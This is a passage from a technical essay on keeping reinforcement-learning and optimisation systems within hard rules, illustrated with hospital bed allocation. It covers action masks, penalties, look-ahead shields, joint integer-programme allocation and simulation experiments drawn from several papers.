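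Other methods estimate the value of each situation, and those estimates must also account for the rules. Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, trained a controller for a simulated aircraft and used only permitted actions to estimate the next situation's value. Suppose choosing either bed C or bed D earns 0.5 today. After C, tomorrow's best option is worth 0.9 but is forbidden, and the best permitted one is worth 0.4. After D, the best option is worth 0.6 and is permitted. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no rules in the estimate, C is valued at 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.31 and D at 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.04, so the model recommends C. When the estimate includes the rules, C's value falls to 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.86, and the model recommends D.

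If the mask is applied only at deployment, the system chooses permitted actions but still plans for later ones that the rules will forbid. Training with the mask avoids this but makes the model dependent on it. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Their largest network scored 45.6 with the mask it had trained with. Without the mask, its score fell to −0.9, because it had never had to learn to tell valid actions from invalid ones. If a hospital's rule-checking program goes down, the recommender should therefore stop too.

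### Penalties in place of a mask

Instead of masking, many designers let the system choose a forbidden option in the simulator, then leave the situation unchanged and return a large negative reward. Stappert and colleagues say that this generally works eventually, but that training takes longer because the system keeps trying forbidden options. A finite penalty is also still a soft constraint. Zhang and colleagues note that the best policy is certain to avoid forbidden options only as the penalty approaches infinity.

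Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, object to penalties for a different reason. Whether an option is permitted is fixed, so one attempt can settle it, whereas rewards vary between attempts. When a penalty is added to the reward, the system has to infer from average rewards whether the option is permitted. They therefore consider penalties a fundamentally flawed way to learn rules.

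Experimental evidence also supports masking. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) compared methods on 16 puzzle tasks, such as filling in a sudoku or placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. One rival method, which adjusts the size of the penalty as it trains, broke a rule in 100% of its training episodes on 13 of the 16 tasks. The paper's masking method broke a rule in 0.1% to 6.1% of episodes, depending on the task.

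The comparison somewhat overstates the difference between the two methods. An episode counts as a failure if a single move breaks a rule, and Han and colleagues gave their own method the written conditions for each move, while the penalty method had to learn them from being told which moves failed. On the smallest sudoku, the penalty method failed in only 0.7% of episodes. Still, a method that breaks rules this often while learning is unfit to learn on real patients.

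### Options that are rarely permitted

Unmasked training can also teach a model to avoid an option even where the rules allow it, which Zabounidis and colleagues call *valid action suppression*. Consider an isolation room that the rules reserve for infectious patients. Most patients in training are not infectious, so choosing the room usually leads to a bad result, and training lowers the room's score. Because the network uses the same parameters for every patient, the score also falls for infectious patients, possibly before any have appeared in training.

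Their theorem gives this a precise form. Let s* be a situation that training has not yet reached, in which option a is permitted. The theorem has two conditions:

- In every situation that training does reach, a is forbidden and worse than the best permitted option by some positive margin.
- The network's internal description of s* overlaps with its descriptions of those situations, weighted by how strongly each one pushes the score of a down.

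If all n options start out equally likely, then after T training steps

π_T(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K) / n

where K is the total suppression over those steps. Each step adds to K an amount that depends on the step size, the overlap, how often the system tries a, and how badly a does. With five beds, the isolation room starts at a probability of 0.2. When K reaches 2, its probability for the infectious patient is at most 0.027, and when K reaches 5 it is at most 0.0013.

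The bound is exponential in K, but not necessarily in the number of training steps. As the system learns to avoid the room, it chooses that room less often, so each step adds less to K. The proof also assumes that the network's internal descriptions stay fixed, but in a real network they change. Zabounidis and colleagues instead measured the overlap in trained networks and found correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.8, so the second condition seems realistic.

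Descending in Craftax is like assigning the isolation room, because the player can do it only on a staircase but must do it to make progress. At the start of training, the probability of descending when on a staircase was 1/43, or about 0.023. Without a mask, this probability fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of play and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

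The unmasked agents did recover. The largest network finished at 43.9 without masks and 45.6 with them, and on an easier version of the game the unmasked agent was slightly ahead. So the main drawback of training without masks in these games was the extra time it took. A simulator can generate another 100 million frames, but a hospital that sees two patients a year with some rare need won't have enough records for the agent to recover.

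A mask at deployment only partly repairs the damage. If the isolation room is the only permitted bed, the mask raises its probability to 1, however low its score. But if an ordinary single room is also permitted, and suppression has pushed the isolation room's score 5 below the single room's, the system picks the isolation room only 0.7% of the time. Choosing the single room breaks no rule, so the hospital won't notice the problem unless it checks how often the model recommends each type of bed for patients who qualify for it.

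### Masks that are themselves learned

Sometimes no program can determine with certainty which options are valid, so a second model has to predict them. Zabounidis and colleagues trained their network to make this prediction alongside its main task, using the true masks as labels, and the predictions were about 99% accurate. With predicted masks, the largest network scored 43.2 on Craftax.

The paper describes the agent's result with predicted masks as a 2% loss, compared with a score of 43.9 for an agent trained without any masks. For a hospital, the more useful comparison is with the same agent under the true masks, which scored 48.8. Replacing the true rules with predictions therefore lowered the score by about 11%.

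With 43 actions and independent errors, a predictor that is 99% accurate would make at least one wrong prediction in about 35% of decisions. A wrong prediction does harm only if it affects the choice, but because the system picks the highest-scoring option marked as valid, one error is enough for it to choose a forbidden option with a high score. Average accuracy can also hide errors on rare options. If a room is permitted for 1% of patients, a predictor that always marks it as forbidden is 99% accurate about that room, but the system never offers it to anyone who needs it.

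A learned mask can't give the hard guarantee because a predicted set may contain options that the real rules forbid. The bound then depends on how the predictor behaves on new patients, and the rules were supposed to make evidence about that unnecessary.

Written rules can fail to guarantee a permitted recommendation if a model has to read the facts that the rules apply to. Han and colleagues gave their system exact rules for sudoku, but in one set of tasks it had to read the digits from images. Their method rules out contradictory readings, such as a cell that contains both 1 and 2, but not readings that are consistent and wrong. The system broke more rules early in training, before it had learned to read the board. A hospital would be in the same position if it applied a deterministic isolation rule to a language model's guess, based on the clinical notes, about whether a patient is infectious.

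The prediction task may still be worth including in training. When true masks were used throughout, it raised the largest network's score from 45.6 to 48.8, although two smaller networks did no better with it. A hospital could train the model this way and still use the written rules as the mask.

### The last isolation room

Every method so far checks one decision at a time, so none of them prevents the dead end described earlier, in which a patient who doesn't need the last isolation room takes it at three o'clock and a patient with tuberculosis arrives at four. Suppose the first patient could have taken an ordinary bed that was also free at three.

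A *look-ahead shield* also checks where each option leads. Rastgoftar's version works backwards from the dead ends, before training begins:

1. List every situation the system could be in.
2. Delete each situation in which no action both obeys the rules now and leads to a situation still on the list.
3. Repeat the second step until a pass deletes nothing.
4. In each remaining situation, permit only the actions that obey the rules and lead to another remaining situation.

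In the ward example, we assume for now that the tuberculosis patient is certain to come. The first pass deletes the situation at four o'clock in which no isolation room is free. The second pass deletes any situation at three o'clock in which the isolation room is the only free bed, because placing the first patient there leads to the situation already deleted. If an ordinary bed is also free at three, the situation remains, but the shield no longer permits the isolation room for the first patient. Later passes check two o'clock, when someone could still have kept an ordinary bed free.

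By construction, every remaining situation has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads to another such situation. As long as the system's model of what happens next is right, it can never reach a situation with no permitted action. In Rastgoftar's simulation, the aircraft started outside its normal range of flight and returned to it without breaking a hard limit. The simulation covered only one simplified aircraft model, with about 10,000 situations and 20 possible actions.

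Hospitals differ from this aircraft in two ways. First, a hospital has far too many possible situations to list. A ward with 30 beds, each either empty or occupied by one of five types of patient, has 6³⁰ possible situations, or about 2 × 10²³. Second, each action in the aircraft model has one definite result, whereas nobody knows in advance which patients will arrive at a hospital. If the procedure had to allow for every possible series of arrivals, it would delete every situation, because enough infectious patients could always arrive to fill any number of rooms.

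A hospital therefore has to accept a low probability of a dead end. Suppose the number of infectious patients who arrive before the next isolation room becomes free follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent arrivals, with an average of 0.5.

| Isolation rooms kept free | Chance of running out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.2% |

The hospital can turn a line of this table into an ordinary allocation rule, such as "a patient who does not need isolation may not take either of the last two isolation rooms". The rule is fixed and easy to check, and it guarantees that the model will not use up the reserve on patients who don't need isolation. But it leaves rooms empty on most days, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the patients who could have used them.

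### When nothing is permitted

Look-ahead can't rule out an empty permitted set, so the program has to handle one. The masked softmax fails on an empty set because it divides zero by zero. Some programs avoid the error by using a large negative score, such as −20, in place of minus infinity. This works while at least one bed is permitted. If every bed is forbidden, they all score −20 and are equally likely, so the system picks a forbidden bed at random. The safe order is to test for an empty set first and compute probabilities only if the set contains at least one bed.

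When the system abstains, it can help the bed manager by recording which rules excluded each bed. If bed B was excluded only because it has no monitor, a portable monitor may make it usable.

Designers sometimes add an option that is always permitted, such as keeping the patient in the emergency department for another hour, so that the set is never empty. The model may then recommend waiting even when a suitable bed is free, because a better one might open later. If the hospital doesn't want this, the mask should permit waiting only when the rules forbid every other option.

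### Rules that have to be discovered

Everything up to this point assumes that someone can write the rules down. Sometimes the only way to find out whether an option is allowed is to try it. A neighbouring hospital may refuse some transfers without ever having published its criteria. Reboul and colleagues study this problem in a simplified form. They describe each combination of situation and action by d numbers x₁, …, x_d, and assume that it is permitted if

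u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + u_d x_d > 0

The weights u are unknown. Each attempt reveals the exact value of the sum, and a forbidden attempt ends the episode.

Suppose d = 2 and the true weights are 0.6 and −0.3. The system tries an option described by (1, 0) and observes 0.6, which is allowed. It then tries (0, 1) and observes −0.3, which is forbidden. These two results determine both weights, so the system can calculate, without trying either option, that (1, 1) is allowed, at 0.3, and (1, 3) is forbidden, at −0.3. After any number of attempts, an option is certified valid if it is allowed under every set of weights that fits the observations, certified invalid if it is forbidden under every such set, and uncertified otherwise.

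A system that never tries an option certified as invalid makes at most d mistakes, however many situations there are, because each mistake supplies a new independent equation and d such equations determine the d weights. Reboul and colleagues also show that the timing of the attempts matters. An optimistic system treats an untried option as if it will succeed and tries it at once, so a failure forfeits the whole episode's rewards. Their alternative plans to collect the guaranteed rewards first, where possible, and to try the uncertain option near the end, when a failure would forfeit little.

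Rules also change, and what the system learned about the old ones can help with the new. If the new weights are within a known distance of the old ones, the system can start with many options already certified. In simulations of 1,000 small random problems, this made learning more efficient, though the benefit shrank as the distance grew. But if the weights have changed by more than the assumed distance, some of those certificates may be wrong.

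The bound of d mistakes holds only if the system sees the exact value each time. A hospital that declines a transfer usually just says no, which gives the system much less information, so it could make more mistakes. Real criteria also may not fit a weighted sum. Most importantly, mistakes must be harmless, as when a booking system rejects a request before anyone has moved the patient. Where a mistake would put a patient in an unsafe bed, the system should treat uncertified options as forbidden and leave staff to find out whether they are allowed.

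## Keeping a whole allocation within capacity and eligibility rules

A mask or a shield checks one patient's options at a time. When patients compete for the same beds, the whole allocation can be impossible or wasteful even if every recommendation passes its check. Suppose beds X and Y are free and two patients are waiting.

| | Bed X | Bed Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Patient 2 | 0.85 | Barred |

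If the system handles the patients separately, it recommends X for both. Each recommendation passes because X is free and suits either patient. Handling them in turn avoids the double booking, but patient 1 takes X and no permitted bed is left for patient 2. Bed Y stays unused, and the total score is 0.90. If the system chooses for both at once, it assigns Y to patient 1 and X to patient 2. Patient 1's score is 0.10 lower, but both patients get a bed and the total rises to 1.65.

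The worse outcome breaks no rule, so a stricter check would not prevent it. It also depends on luck, since taking patient 2 first would have given the better result. The same problem could arise in the operating theatres described earlier, which are assigned patients in turn. *Interactive Recommendations for Optimal Allocations in Markets with Constraints* (Erginbas, Phade and Ramchandran, 2022) gives the example of a system that sends too many people to one popular restaurant.

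### Choosing for everyone at once

Ferzana's integer programme, introduced earlier, limits how many units of each resource the hospital can hand out. For the two patients it also needs the eligibility rules and a limit of one bed each:

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, subject to

- xᵢⱼ ≤ eᵢⱼ for every patient i and resource j
- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every patient i
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Cⱼ for every resource j

Here xᵢⱼ marks who gets what and Cⱼ is the capacity, as in Ferzana's version. The model's score is sᵢⱼ, and eᵢⱼ is 1 if the rules allow the pairing and 0 if they don't. Five allocations in the example satisfy all the constraints: nobody placed (total 0), patient 1 in Y (0.80), patient 2 in X (0.85), patient 1 in X (0.90), and patient 1 in Y with patient 2 in X (1.65).

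The safety argument for a single choice also applies to a whole allocation, and the hospital doesn't have to trust the software that solves the optimisation problem. A short separate program can count the patients in each bed and look up whether each pairing is allowed, much as Sha's verified routine checks that a list is in order.

However, errors in the scores spread further than before. If bed Y is really worth nothing to patient 1, the joint choice still puts patient 1 there because the model overrated the bed, and it yields 0.85 where taking turns would have yielded 0.90.

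Assigning thirty patients to thirty beds involves 900 yes-or-no decisions. Integer programmes of that size can be slow to solve, but a fast linear programming method solves this one because, as Erginbas and colleagues show, allowing fractions such as half a bed cannot raise the best total. The result covers limits per person and per resource, but not some other hospital rules. Suppose three nurse-hours remain and two equally urgent patients each need two. With fractions allowed, the best plan treats one and a half patients, which the hospital cannot do. It then needs a general integer solver, which may take too long to prove that it has found the best allocation. If the solver stops early with a feasible allocation, the hospital loses some quality but still follows every rule.

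Prices can also solve this problem, an approach that Erginbas and colleagues describe as standard in markets. In a hospital, the price is just a number that the system subtracts from the score, and no money changes hands. It makes the choice for one patient take the other patient's interests into account. At a price of 0.30 for bed X, patient 1 gets 0.60 from X and 0.80 from Y, so Y is now the better choice. Patient 2 still gets 0.55 from X, which is better than having no bed. Any price between 0.10 and 0.85 leads to the joint optimum.

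Choosing all the assignments together requires knowing who is waiting. A hospital could solve the programme every hour for everyone in the queue, but it would still need the reserve of isolation rooms described earlier.

### When a patient gets nothing

Some patients will go without extra care under any method, and the hospital needs to record why. *Learning Who Benefits Most* (Zaccagnino, Girolamo and colleagues, 2026) describes PROMETHEUS, a system with this record built in. It selects which patients in a region should move to more intensive care, such as remote monitoring or support after discharge. It first filters patients by eligibility. Support after discharge, for example, may require a recent hospital stay.

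For each service p that remains, the model estimates

τₚ(w) = E[Y⁽ᵖ⁾ − Y⁽⁰⁾ | W = w]

among eligible patients. W is what the system knows about a patient before the decision, Y⁽ᵖ⁾ is the outcome with the service, and Y⁽⁰⁾ is the outcome if current care continues. The outcome might be days out of hospital over the next year.

Nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient, so the method starts from two predictions and corrects them with what happened. Suppose the models predict 350 days with the service and 340 without, and the patient received it and had 354 days. If similar patients had a 25% chance of receiving the service, the corrected estimate is

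(350 − 340) + (354 − 350) / 0.25 = 26 days.

A single such figure is very noisy, but under the method's assumptions the errors average out over many patients. If only 1% of similar patients had received the service, the same calculation would give 410 days, which is more than a year. Zaccagnino and colleagues therefore test separately whether the records contain enough comparable patients, both with and without the service, before letting the system recommend it.

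| What the system finds | What happens |
|---|---|
| Best supported service exceeds a minimum benefit, and there is capacity | The patient gets the service |
| Best supported service exceeds the minimum, but there is no capacity | The system records a deferral, and the recommendation stands |
| No supported service exceeds the minimum | Current care continues |
| No service has enough evidence | The system abstains and a professional reviews the case |

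The distinctions matter for planning because a region that recorded deferred patients as people who would not benefit would underestimate how much capacity it needs. The formula leaves one gap, since a patient whom the rules bar from every service also ends up in the last row. Zaccagnino and colleagues ask for records that list the admissible services and the reason for abstention, which would separate these patients from the others in that row. Their tests, on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, appear to count the last two rows together as abstention.

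PROMETHEUS learns to rank patient-and-service pairs by benefit, but an integer programme also needs the size of each benefit. In the two-bed example, the order is patient 1 in X, then patient 2 in X, then patient 1 in Y. Lowering the last score from 0.80 to 0.01 doesn't change that order, but it reduces the total for placing both patients to 0.86, so the programme puts patient 1 in X and leaves patient 2 without a bed. The system therefore converts its ranking into estimates of benefit before it allocates anything. Those estimates are comparable only if every service has the same outcome, time period and alternative, so palliative care, which has a different aim, is left out of the ranking.

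In the main description, each patient first gets a single recommended service, and the integer programme then decides which recommendations to carry out. In the two-bed example, this would recommend X to both patients, give it to patient 1 and defer patient 2, leaving Y empty. The constraints in the appendix let the programme choose any supported service above the minimum, which would place both patients. A hospital that adopts a design like this should use the appendix version. Otherwise it will again defer patients it could have placed, which joint choice was meant to prevent.

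### Moving a proposal to the nearest feasible one

Language models can propose an allocation without supplying a score for every alternative. One option is then *projection*, which replaces an infeasible proposal s′ with the closest feasible one:

minimise distance(s, s′), subject to cost(s) ≤ B

where B is the budget. Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, describe such a system at Meta. A video service collects candidate videos from several sources, and every three days a language model proposes how to divide a fixed budget among them. A deterministic optimiser leaves the proposal alone if it fits the budget and otherwise returns the nearest division that does.

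Suppose a model proposes 50, 40 and 30 nurse-hours for three wards, but only 100 hours are available. Projection using ordinary straight-line distance takes 6.7 hours from each ward, leaving 43.3, 33.3 and 23.3. This meets the limit but doesn't account for which ward could best spare the hours. If the third ward is unsafe below 28 hours, projection will keep it at or above that level only if someone has included the minimum in the constraints.

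Projection works worse for beds. If a model proposes X for both patients, removing either placement changes one entry in the plan, while moving patient 1 to Y changes two, one deleted and one added. The feasible plan with the fewest changed entries therefore leaves one patient without a bed. A distance measure that penalised unplaced patients would fix this example, but a hospital that has scores would do better to maximise them directly.

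CORAL's budget guarantee does not ensure that an allocation is beneficial. In its second round on the video service, the language model shifted the budget too aggressively, and the change had no measurable benefit even though it stayed within budget. After further rounds, an experiment with millions of users found 0.16% more viewing sessions at no extra serving cost. The guarantee also requires the optimiser to be able to calculate how much of the budget an allocation will use. Shares of a retrieval budget are easy to add up, whereas the nurse-hours that next week's patients will need must be estimated.

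### When there are too many allocations to list

Ten patients can fill ten suitable beds in 3,628,800 ways, so a network cannot have one output for each. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman–Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets*, have the network output a short list of scores instead, and let an optimiser assemble the allocation from them. The optimiser, which they call a decoder, picks the permitted allocation a with the largest value of

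ψ(a) + Σₖ zₖφₖ(a)

The term ψ(a) is the immediate reward. The terms φₖ(a) describe the hospital just after the allocation, such as how many patients remain in each queue and how many are on each ward. The network outputs a score zₖ for each of these terms, meant to express how much one more patient in that queue or ward changes future rewards.

Take the medical patients from the earlier example, who wait in the emergency department while their own ward fills up. Suppose the network scores each extra patient at −2 if they are waiting, −0.5 if they are on the medical ward and −1 if they are on the surgical ward. Using the surgical ward also carries an immediate penalty of 0.3. Moving a waiting patient to the medical ward adds 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to the total, and moving one to the surgical ward adds 2 − 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The optimiser therefore fills the medical beds first and then the surgical ones,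 without exceeding the number of free beds or waiting patients. On a quieter night the network might score waiting at −1. Moving a patient to a surgical bed would then change the total by 1 − 1 − 0.3 = −0.3, so the patient would stay in the emergency department.

With two types of patient and two wards, the network outputs six scores, however many patients are waiting. Standard reinforcement learning methods can train it, because they adjust how likely the network is to output particular scores and don't need to differentiate through the optimiser.

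Within one decision, this simple version counts the fifth patient sent to a ward exactly as much as the first. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this limitation on a small simulated inventory problem in which goods move between locations. When transfers arrived without losses, the learned policy cost 1.0% more than the best possible one. When large transfers became much less efficient than small ones, the excess grew to 11.4%. Adding squares and products of the quantities kept the excess to 0.6% or less, but requires many more scores and a harder optimisation at every decision. On a simulated service network with two types of customer and two groups of five servers, the simple version cost between 1.1% and 2.5% more than the optimum.

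The paper also proves a bound on the total loss. Let Ω be the largest error that the best linear scores make when comparing two permitted allocations, and let γ be the discount factor. The total loss is at most the average Ω divided by 1 − γ, plus whatever the training failed to learn. If Ω averages 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the first term is 1. The bound is hard to calculate in practice because Ω depends on the optimal policy, which is unknown.

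### Letting the model break ties

Maximising the total score can leave a patient without a bed even when there is room for everyone. Suppose patient 1 scores 0.90 for X and 0.10 for Y, and patient 2 scores 0.70 for X and is barred from Y. Placing both patients means giving Y to patient 1 and X to patient 2, for a total of 0.80. Giving X to patient 1 and nothing to patient 2 totals 0.90, so the integer programme selects that allocation.

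A hospital that objects to this can put the goals in strict order. It first finds the largest number of patients it can place, N*, and then solves the programme again with the extra constraint

Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = N*

The second step maximises the scores, but only among allocations that place N* patients. Mathematicians call this a *lexicographic* order because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

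A kidney exchange arranges donor swaps between patients whose relatives are willing to donate a kidney but are not compatible with them. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked people to choose between hypothetical patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. They used the answers to estimate a weight for each type of patient. Their algorithm first maximises the number of transplants and uses the weights only to choose among the matchings that achieve that maximum.

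Suppose one matching gives kidneys to three patients with weights of 0.2 each, and another gives them to two patients with weights of 1 each. Choosing by total weight would favour the second, 2 to 0.6, and result in one fewer transplant. The lexicographic method picks the first. Even if the survey or the statistics were badly wrong, the learned weights could not reduce the number of transplants.

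The weights could still decide who gets a kidney. In simulations, Freedman and colleagues found that the exact size of the weights mattered little beyond the order they implied, but using them at all significantly changed which types of patient received kidneys. A patient type at the bottom of the order loses every tie, which can add up to a serious disadvantage in an exchange with many ties. Putting the number of transplants first is also a value judgement, though one that people can read and argue about.

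### Suggestions that crowd each other out

In the cases so far, the system's choice takes effect directly. Often, though, a system only makes suggestions, people decide whether to follow them, and a separate fixed rule assigns the places. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies this in New York, where eighth-grade students rank high-school courses and a central algorithm assigns each student to one. The city offers more than 900 of these courses, which it calls programs, and tells applicants whether their chance of an offer is High (at least 99%), Medium or Low.

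The researchers wanted to suggest good courses to students at middle schools that had sent few students to high-performing high schools. They allowed a suggestion only if the student's chance was High, the journey took at most 45 minutes, and the high school met set standards for graduation, college readiness and safety. In the 2024–25 data, about 11,500 students qualified for at least one of 56 courses.

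Each suggestion is sound by itself, but a chance stays High only if other applicants behave as they did before. To test this, Chiang and colleagues simulated the 2024–25 match again with some students adding a suggested course to the top of their list. They first sent every permitted suggestion. The acceptance rate among students with a High chance fell below 80% at 7 of the 56 courses when 20% of students followed a suggestion, and at 15 when 50% did.

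Students with the fewest alternatives did worst. At 20% take-up, those with only one suitable course got into it 51.6% of the time, compared with 91.3% for students with five or more. Students in areas with few good schools all get the same course suggestions.

The remedy is a *nudge capacity*, a limit on how many students may receive a suggestion for each course. It differs from the number of seats, because most people ignore a suggestion. The researchers calculated it from the previous year's applications:

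1. Start with limits high enough for every qualifying student to get every permitted suggestion.
2. Simulate which students follow the suggestions, and run the matching algorithm.
3. Lower the limit for any course whose acceptance rate is below the target, and raise it where there is room to spare.
4. Repeat until no limit changes.

An integer programme then assigns the suggestions within these limits, maximising Σᵢ √kᵢ, where kᵢ is the number of suggestions student i receives. Two suggestions add 1.41 to this sum if one student receives both and 2 if two students receive one each, so the programme spreads them out. The table gives the simulated results at 20% take-up with a target of 80%.

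| Method | Suggestions | Students who get any | Acceptance at suggested courses | Students placed in one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Limits only | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Limits and spreading | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

The limits alone prevented most rejections but placed slightly fewer students than sending everything. Spreading the suggestions more than made up for this, and students with only one suitable course now got into it 76.2% of the time. These figures are probably close to a best case, because the simulation used the same year's applications to set the limits and to test them.

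Chiang and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in the 2025–26 admissions round. They emailed suggestions for 15 courses to the families of 444 students, with limits set for 95% acceptance even if 40% of students followed a suggestion. Another 822 students got no such email. In the emailed group, 16.4% of students ranked a suggested course, while 10.5% of the other group ranked a course the system would have suggested. The shares who got a place in such a course were 5.6% and 3.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

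The emails changed applications, but the trial does not show that the limits prevented congestion. No group received unlimited suggestions, and a few hundred emails would probably not have overcrowded the courses anyway. Of the 25 emailed students whose application reached a suggested course, none was turned away. With so few cases, the true rejection rate could be as high as 11%, so even the 95% target is unconfirmed.

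Last year's applications also predict this year's imperfectly. When the researchers recalculated the limits with 2025–26 applications, the new limits correlated closely with the old ones overall (0.945). But the limit fell to zero at 4 of the 15 courses, because the simulation could no longer meet the target there even without extra suggestions. Some of the other changes reflect gaps in the newer data. A nudge capacity therefore strictly limits the number of suggestions, but it is only an estimate of how many the courses can absorb.

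The limits protect only students with a High chance. A student with a Medium chance can lose a place to someone who followed a suggestion, and Chiang and colleagues accept this as a policy choice that another city could make differently. In a simulation where every student followed a suggestion, the 15 courses could take 873 of the 4,982 students who qualified. Better suggestions could not place more of them without displacing other students with a High chance, unless the city added seats.

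## Experiments in simulated operations

A mask restricts a model to permitted options, but it also changes what the model learns and how well it chooses. Researchers usually measure these effects in a simulator, where they can train the same model with and without the mask and compare the two over thousands of simulated days.

Stappert and colleagues did this for problems from a car factory, an energy manager and a warehouse. Some of their masks remove only impossible moves, and others encode the rules of thumb mentioned earlier. The researchers expect staff to trust a system more if it follows rules they recognise, but no staff took part in the experiments.

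### Painting cars

Cars reach a paint shop in random colour order, and the goal is to change colours as few times as possible. Before painting, the cars pass through a buffer of parallel lanes. At each step, the system either stores the next car at the back of a lane or releases the car at the front of one.

The study tested four masks:

- The first removes impossible moves, such as storing a car in a full lane.
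- The second releases a car that matches the current colour whenever one is at the front of a lane.
- The third sends an incoming car of the current colour straight through an empty lane.
- The fourth stores a car behind another of the same colour.

The second and third masks are provably optimal whenever they apply. The fourth is only plausible, so it has the lowest priority when the masks are combined.

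With the largest buffer, eight lanes of eight spaces, the system with all four masks caused about half as many colour changes as the system with none. With two lanes of two spaces, there was almost no difference. In one mid-sized version, the unmasked system took 500,000 training steps to reach positive rewards, while the system with only the first mask earned them from the first episode. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because the unmasked system lost 10 points for each impossible move and the masked one could not make any. But adding more masks generally reduced colour changes further, so the managers' advice seems to have helped too.

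### Cutting peak electricity use

In the second problem, a company pays heavily if its electricity load reaches a limit of 1.24 in any quarter of an hour. It can lower the load by switching off the air conditioning, but by law only three times a day. The system receives a forecast for the next period and decides whether to use one of the three switch-offs. It gets a reward only at the end of the day, which is 1 if the load stayed below the limit throughout and −1 otherwise.

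The mask allows switching off only when the forecast reaches a threshold. The table shows the share of 100 simulated days on which the trained system succeeded. Noise is the standard deviation of the forecast error.

| Noise | No mask, or threshold of 0.20 to 0.60 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 1.00 | Threshold 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 46% | 74% | 85% |
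| 0.20 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 17% | 23% | 48% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

The unmasked system probably failed because it never succeeded during training. An untrained policy that switches off half the time uses up its three chances in about six quarter-hours. If every day then ends with a reward of −1, the rewards don't show which choices were better.

The strictest mask nearly solves the problem by itself, though. The true load follows the same curve every day, and since three chances are enough for a perfect score, at most three periods can reach 1.24. With perfect forecasts, a one-line program that switches off whenever the forecast reaches 1.24 would succeed every day without learning. The study did not test such a program, so the learned part may have contributed little to the 100% result. TR 5469 warns about this situation, in which a limiter leaves the model nothing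 useful to do.

When forecasts are noisy, the mask can also block the action the company needs. At a noise level of 0.40, the forecast for a true load of 1.30 falls below 1.20 about 40% of the time. A hospital would run the same risk if it let a model call in extra nurses only when forecast occupancy passed a threshold.

### Restocking a warehouse

The warehouse in the third problem faces random demand that averages five items per period. It pays 1 for each item left in stock and a penalty for each sale lost when stock runs out. Orders come in multiples of ten and arrive after either exactly four periods or a random delay of one to eight periods.

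Both masks use a standard formula, which orders enough to bring the stock on hand and on order up to a target. One mask permits any order within ten items of the formula's quantity, and the other permits any order at least as large as that quantity. These are the average costs per period:

| Penalty per lost sale | Delay | No mask | Close to the formula | At least the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
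| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

When a lost sale costs 4, the masks reduce the average cost by 2% to 5%. When a lost sale costs 1, they increase the average cost, by 9% and 16% with random delays. The formula approaches the best policy as the penalty for a lost sale grows, so it suits a warehouse where running out is very expensive. If losing a sale costs no more than storing an item for one period, ordering less than the formula's quantity can be better. The mask that requires at least that quantity forbids this, which may be why it did worst.

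Stappert and colleagues trained one policy for each setting, so luck in training could explain some of the smaller differences. But the pattern is the same for fixed and random delays, which makes it more credible.

A mask therefore improves results when its rule is sound and worsens them when the rule fits the situation poorly. The same formula did both here, and the main difference was the price of a lost sale. A hospital should keep its isolation rule even if the rule raises costs. But it should use a rule of thumb such as "fill the emptiest ward first" only if the rule beats an unmasked system in a test, and the rule may need retesting when demand or staffing changes.

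Stappert and colleagues also suggest that managers could add a mask to a trained system without retraining it. Their experiments don't test this, because each masked system was trained with its mask in place.

### A mask taken from past transfers

People wrote all of these masks by hand, but a hospital might prefer to derive a mask from records of what its clinicians have done. Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026) tried this in *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization*, using a simulator they built from about 60,000 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. They raised arrivals to 25% above normal to strain the simulated hospital.

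A separate learned agent controls each department. It chooses how much to speed up discharge, from 0 to 15%, and what share of incoming patients to admit, from none to all. Agents in neighbouring departments exchange a running average of their recent choices, and each agent's reward depends on its neighbours' queues as well as its own.

The mask removes any pathway that breaks guidelines for critical care or has no precedent in the records. The paper doesn't explain how the mask applies to the agents' choices. For example, a rule against sending a very ill patient to a ward without resuscitation equipment doesn't translate directly into a rule about admitting 50% of arrivals.

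Over 4,000 simulated hours, total delay was 117,478 hours when no department adapted, 43,149 under a simple threshold rule, and 2,081 with the full system. Zhang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time to find out what each contributed (*ablation*). They used a new set of random runs for this, so the full system's total delay in the ablation differs from 2,081 hours.

| Version | Total delay in hours | Premature discharge from intensive care |
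|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2,835 ± 972 | 0.211% |
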